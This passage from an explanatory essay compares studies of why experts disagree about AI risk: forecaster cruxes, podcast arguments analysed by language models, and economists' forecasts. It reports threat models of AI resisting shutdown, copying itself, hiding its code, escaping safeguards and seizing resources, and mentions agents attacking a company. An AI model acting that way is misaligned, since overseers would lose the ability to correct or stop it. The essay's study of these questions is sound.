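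Otherwise, the groups had mostly different cruxes:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: risk if it happens | Concerned: risk if not | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Sceptics: risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 6% | 32% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 28% | 17% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Major powers declare war on each other | 40% | 19% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
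| Weapons or technologies that could cause extinction are expected | 25% | 25% | 0.75% | 0.19% |

(The figures are group medians, so a row's two figures don't always average to the group's overall median.)

Each group would learn most if the experts it trusted changed their minds. That may be sensible, since those experts would presumably have a good reason, but it doesn't tell us what the reason would be. People often debate fast economic growth before 2030 and many advances in AI's abilities, but it turned out that learning whether these would happen would do little to change the groups' views.

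Most of the study's questions don't have to be settled until 2030, but at least one appears to have been answered early. By Todd's account, AI had solved new mathematical problems by September 2026, though perhaps not in a way that meets the study's exact criteria. The sceptics had thought this twice as likely as the concerned group did (20% against 10%), so the more worried side was not simply the one that expected faster progress. The result should hardly affect the dispute, because the concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 20% if AI solved such problems and 24% if it didn't, and the sceptics' estimates were 0.12% and 0.10%.

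The strongest crux is whether AI can do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. METR's investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face bears on this, because the sceptics had said they would respond to real demonstrations of danger more than to theory, and hundreds of agents attacking another company is such a demonstration. However, METR was establishing what those agents did, not whether AI has these abilities.

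### Agreement about the next thousand years

The two groups agreed more about the distant future than about this century. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would be better than people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But the concerned group's median estimate of the year by which AI would have displaced humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

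The 405-year gap exists partly because some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that people would remain necessary for many odd tasks. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether it would remain difficult for those systems to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These are mostly disagreements about causes and forecasts.

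Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, and the sceptics gave 30%. These figures are so close partly because of the longer period, and partly because the list of outcomes was broader, including the loss of half the population and a very large fall in human well-being. Within this century, the groups still disagreed widely even when less extreme disasters were counted. The median forecast for AI killing more than 60% of humanity by 2100 was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics.

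Rosenberg and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and needed strong evidence to expect a sudden end to humanity. The concerned group started with the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of others, such as large mammals on most continents. Both observations are true, but the groups disagree about which one applies better to AI, and history can't settle that.

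The study included only 22 people, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed and were willing to collaborate. It shows why those people still disagreed after long discussion, but other sceptics or safety researchers might have given different reasons.

### What experts say on a podcast

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a larger study, analysed what guests said about AI between April 2018 and March 2026 on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, entrepreneurs and others. It used language models to identify each guest's conclusions about the effects of AI and the premises behind them, and to label each premise as a fact, forecast, causal claim, definition or value. Two models worked separately, and a third compared their results and made the final decision.

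In about three-quarters of the arguments, the models added premises that seemed to be missing. These were most often values and definitions, which speakers tend to take for granted. For example, someone who argues that AI should be slowed down because it could kill everyone will rarely state the premise that killing everyone is bad.

The researchers then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, even if the speakers had never met. On existential risk, 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions produced more than 9,000 pairs in which the two speakers were different people. In 82% of these pairs, the models judged that nobody could consistently hold both conclusions. Next, the researchers looked for the points where the arguments clashed, and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were resolved.

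The table gives the share of root disagreements from each source, with that source's share of all premises in brackets:

| Source | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecasts | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Facts | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Values | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 33.4% (25.6%) |

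(The 33.4% for companionship is a share of all disagreements, including those that depend on others. Definitions make up the small remainder in each debate.)

Two-thirds of the root disagreements about existential risk concern causes and forecasts, which make up a much smaller share of the premises. Facts and values make up a smaller share of the root disagreements than of the premises. The low figure for facts is partly to be expected, because good debaters mention facts their opponents already accept and argue about what follows from them.

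The number of pairs makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because each conclusion appears in dozens of them. Koçak and colleagues allow for this by repeatedly resampling the conclusions instead of the pairs. The excess of causal disagreements about existential risk is 11.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval by this method of 6.4 to 16.9. The excess of forecasts is 15.0 points, with an interval of 11.1 to 19.0.

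### LeCun against Yampolskiy

Yann LeCun told Fridman that people exaggerate the catastrophic risks of AI, and that developers can manage those risks by improving AI gradually and adding countermeasures as they go. He argued that an AI system built to manipulate people would have to get past each person's own AI assistant, which would be at least as smart and would work like a spam filter. He also argued that countermeasures have followed breakthroughs throughout history, and that advances in AI will spread too quickly through the industry for any single company or country to gain a lasting advantage.

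Roman Yampolskiy argued that controlling a superintelligent system forever is impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine. Guaranteeing safety would mean writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more, while the system rewrote itself and dealt with malicious people. The system could also store parts of its code elsewhere, where nobody had checked them. Unlike a mistake in cybersecurity, one that caused extinction would leave no chance to recover.

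Koçak and colleagues find three root disagreements here. The first is about a forecast, whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The second is causal, about whether many good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. The models classed the third as factual because it concerns whether the history of countermeasures applies to dangers that allow no recovery. That label is debatable, since Yampolskiy can accept the history and still object that it is weak evidence about a new kind of danger, which is closer to a causal claim.

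Neither man thinks extinction is acceptable, so they don't disagree about values in that sense. Their conclusions may also conflict less than they appear to, since Yampolskiy says nobody can *guarantee* permanent safety and LeCun says the risks are manageable. Nobody can guarantee that a bridge will never collapse, but most people still drive across bridges. To conclude that catastrophe is highly probable, Yampolskiy also needs to claim that a system without a guarantee will probably fail over a long enough period. LeCun needs to show that a filter that usually works is good enough when one failure could be irreversible.

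### Jobs and companionship are different disputes

The debate over jobs relies much more on forecasts. Most optimists on the podcast expect machines to take over some work and people to find new work, as they have in the past. Pessimists reply that AI can do mental work too, so there may be no new work for people to move into.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. Altman expects the change to make society richer and better overall, while Dalio wants governments to treat it as an emergency. They disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared and whether displaced workers will recover without government help. They also differ about values, including how much society owes people who lose out from a change that is beneficial on average. Data on wages and employment could narrow the first two disagreements, but even perfect data couldn't settle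 the differences in values.

Values and definitions matter most in the debate about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who makes them, said that conversations with AI can measurably reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute her measurements, but he thought real human contact was better, so he might not count a lower loneliness score as a success. The models classified only a quarter of the pairs of opposing conclusions in this debate as truly incompatible, which suggests that the speakers were often discussing different things. However, the sample was small (36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions), so the higher counts for values and definitions could be due to chance.

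All these results come from one podcast, whose host chooses the guests and likes scientific and technical arguments. Interviews with trade unionists or bishops might have contained more disputes about values. Language models also did nearly all the coding. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked the arguments against summaries that models had also written. Their check did not cover whether the models correctly identified where two arguments clashed, which is the step that produces the percentages.

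### The pace of AI, or its effects?

Experts' forecasts can also show where they disagree, without anyone interpreting their arguments. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with economists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title, the participants were 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026.

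The economists gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030, using scenarios much like LEAP's. They also forecast economic growth and other outcomes, both overall and assuming rapid progress. Two economists who disagree about growth may therefore disagree about how fast AI will improve, or about how a given improvement would affect the economy.

The law of total variance separates the two. If *Y* is economic growth and *S* is the scenario, then

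Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *S*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *S*]).

The first term on the right is the average spread of growth within a scenario. The other is the spread between the scenarios' average growth rates. Karger and colleagues split each term again, into uncertainty in each forecaster's own mind and disagreement between forecasters. The economists' results were:

| Share of total variance | GDP growth, 2030 | GDP growth, 2050 | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 |
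|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about effects at a given pace | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about effects at a given pace | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty arising from the pace of AI | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the pace of AI | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Disagreement between economists accounts for only about a sixth of the variance in their forecasts of growth in 2030, and nearly all of that disagreement is about AI's effects. Most of the variance comes from each economist's own stated uncertainty.

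Karger and colleagues present this as evidence against Cunningham (2025), which concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." The economists' written reasons fit Karger and colleagues' finding. Many expected even very capable AI to change the economy slowly, because businesses took decades to benefit fully from electricity and personal computers. Others mentioned shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and trade wars.

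The method can detect disagreement about pace when that disagreement matters. Suppose one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Another gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Both are only moderately uncertain about growth within each scenario, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points if progress is rapid and 0.6 points otherwise. Disagreement about pace then accounts for 11% of the total variance, and disagreement about effects accounts for only 3%.

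One weakness is that the calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios. Economists disagreed about which of those was likelier, with the middle half giving the slow scenario anywhere from 17% to 60%. The calculation would count any effect of this on their growth forecasts as disagreement about AI's effects. But the error should be small, because the median economist expected growth of 2.0% after slow progress and 2.6% after moderate progress. If their probabilities had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the resulting spread in growth forecasts would be about 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18 points. That would account for roughly 1.5% of the total variance, still far below 16%. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two people may have imagined different AI abilities under the same scenario label.

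Disagreement about how fast AI will progress can't matter much among people who expect the pace to have small effects. The median economist expected growth of 3.3% in 2030 after rapid progress, about one percentage point more than in the other scenarios. Two economists who shared that view but differed by 30 points on the chance of rapid progress would have growth forecasts only about 0.3 points apart. If both instead expected rapid progress to bring growth of 18% a year, their forecasts would be more than four points apart.

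Some economists do consider growth like that. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu, who projects that AI will raise American productivity by a total of 0.71% over ten years, with Anton Korinek, whose scenarios include growth of up to 18% a year. The article first examines the disagreement over which jobs AI can automate, which is partly about AI itself. Karger and colleagues' result is good evidence about the economists they surveyed, but it doesn't show that the most optimistic technologists and the most sceptical economists disagree for the same reason. It also doesn't directly address extinction, for which LEAP's experts estimated very different risks under slow and rapid AI progress.

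### The main positions

People who fear losing control of AI argue that developers don't know how to make a very capable system pursue the goals they intend. They think a system with almost any goal would have reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off, and that companies under competitive pressure will build such systems anyway. Some of the concerned participants added that survival would require many things to go right. Koçak and colleagues found that the most common argument of this kind on the podcast, made by twelve speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans.

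Sceptics about extinction reply that many things would have to go wrong in a short time. AI would have to become extremely capable, acquire harmful goals, escape every safeguard and then kill even people in remote places. Multiplying several modest probabilities gives a small one. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration also distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning without real examples, and expected people to notice problems and fix them. They still took the risk seriously, and one of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

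Both sides can describe their favoured outcome as the default and the other's as a long series of unlikely steps. If five safeguards each have an independent 50% chance of failing, the probability of disaster is about 3% when all five must fail and about 97% when one failure is enough. Whether one failure is enough is a causal question, much like the one that divides LeCun and Yampolskiy.

More confident optimists, such as LeCun, doubt that the danger will arise at all. Ten speakers on the podcast said there was no credible path to superintelligence soon. Others argued that AI needn't have the drives that make animals fight for survival, because people design AI, whereas evolution shaped animals. Koçak and colleagues summarise the dispute as design against emergence, meaning whether developers can anticipate what they build or will be surprised by its abilities and faults. Field divides experts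 in a similar way, into those with a "tool" outlook and those with an "agent" outlook.

People who put present harms first may have no settled view on any of this. They disagree with the other camps largely about priorities. Someone could believe there is a 5% risk of catastrophe and still put present harms first if she thought nobody knew how to reduce that risk.

Other experts expect AI's abilities to improve quickly but its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, a view that fits neither the optimists nor the pessimists. Many of the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed seem to lean this way. On average they gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030, yet the median economist expected economic growth of 2.5% a year, barely above the recent 2.4%.

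Someone with this view can still want governments to act. Of the economists surveyed, 71.8% supported retraining for workers who lose their jobs to automation. Part of the view is testable. If AI's abilities kept rising quickly while most organisations changed slowly, that would support it, but a sudden transformation of the economy within a few years of an advance would count heavily against it. Concerned researchers could object that an AI system able to act on its own might not need organisations to adopt it first.

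### Values, interests and identity

Experts may reach their conclusions for personal reasons and find the causal arguments afterwards. A company head has money at stake, a safety researcher has built a career on studying the danger, and both have friends who would be dismayed if they changed sides.

Koçak and colleagues answer that their method recovers values speakers leave unstated, and that the adversarial collaboration also pointed to causes and forecasts after months of discussion. These replies help only partly. A language model fills a gap in an argument with a premise that makes the argument coherent, which may not be the speaker's actual reason. The collaboration also relied largely on what people said. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers hold their opinions.

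Other evidence suggests that arguments alone don't explain the disagreement. Each side in the collaboration said it would learn most if its own trusted experts changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants expected those experts to have found new information, but a wish to agree with peers would produce the same answers. A researcher could separate the two explanations by telling some participants that their peers had changed their minds after a specific discovery, and telling others only about the discovery. If only the first group changed their estimates, loyalty or deference would be the better explanation.

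In the 2022 tournament, the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the near future. They also overestimated how worried other people were. One would expect this from people who look for confirming evidence when their forecasts can't soon be proven wrong, but also from people who sincerely believe that AI will be safe until it becomes much more capable. The pattern therefore counts only weakly against the strongest believers.

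Financial interest explains even less, because people use it to explain opposite statements. If the head of an AI company says the technology is safe, critics can say he wants to avoid regulation, and if he says it might kill everyone, they can say he wants to make his product sound powerful. So we can't use financial interest to predict which he will say. A motive also doesn't make an argument wrong: LeCun's claim about AI assistants and spam filters would be just as good or bad if he had no career in AI.

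Values have a clearer role in deciding what to do, because they affect how much risk a person will accept. They may also affect how hard someone looks for evidence of a catastrophe, but they can't logically make one more or less probable. One sceptic in the collaboration thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance, so he could agree with his opponents about policy while disputing nearly all of their forecasts.

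In Karger and colleagues' study, economists and the public made similar forecasts about the economy but disagreed about how to respond. They forecast similar economic growth in 2030 (2.5% and 2.4%, respectively) and a similar share of adults in the labour force (61% and 62%). Yet 57.1% of the public supported a government job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of economists. Some of that gap may come from different beliefs about what a job guarantee would do.
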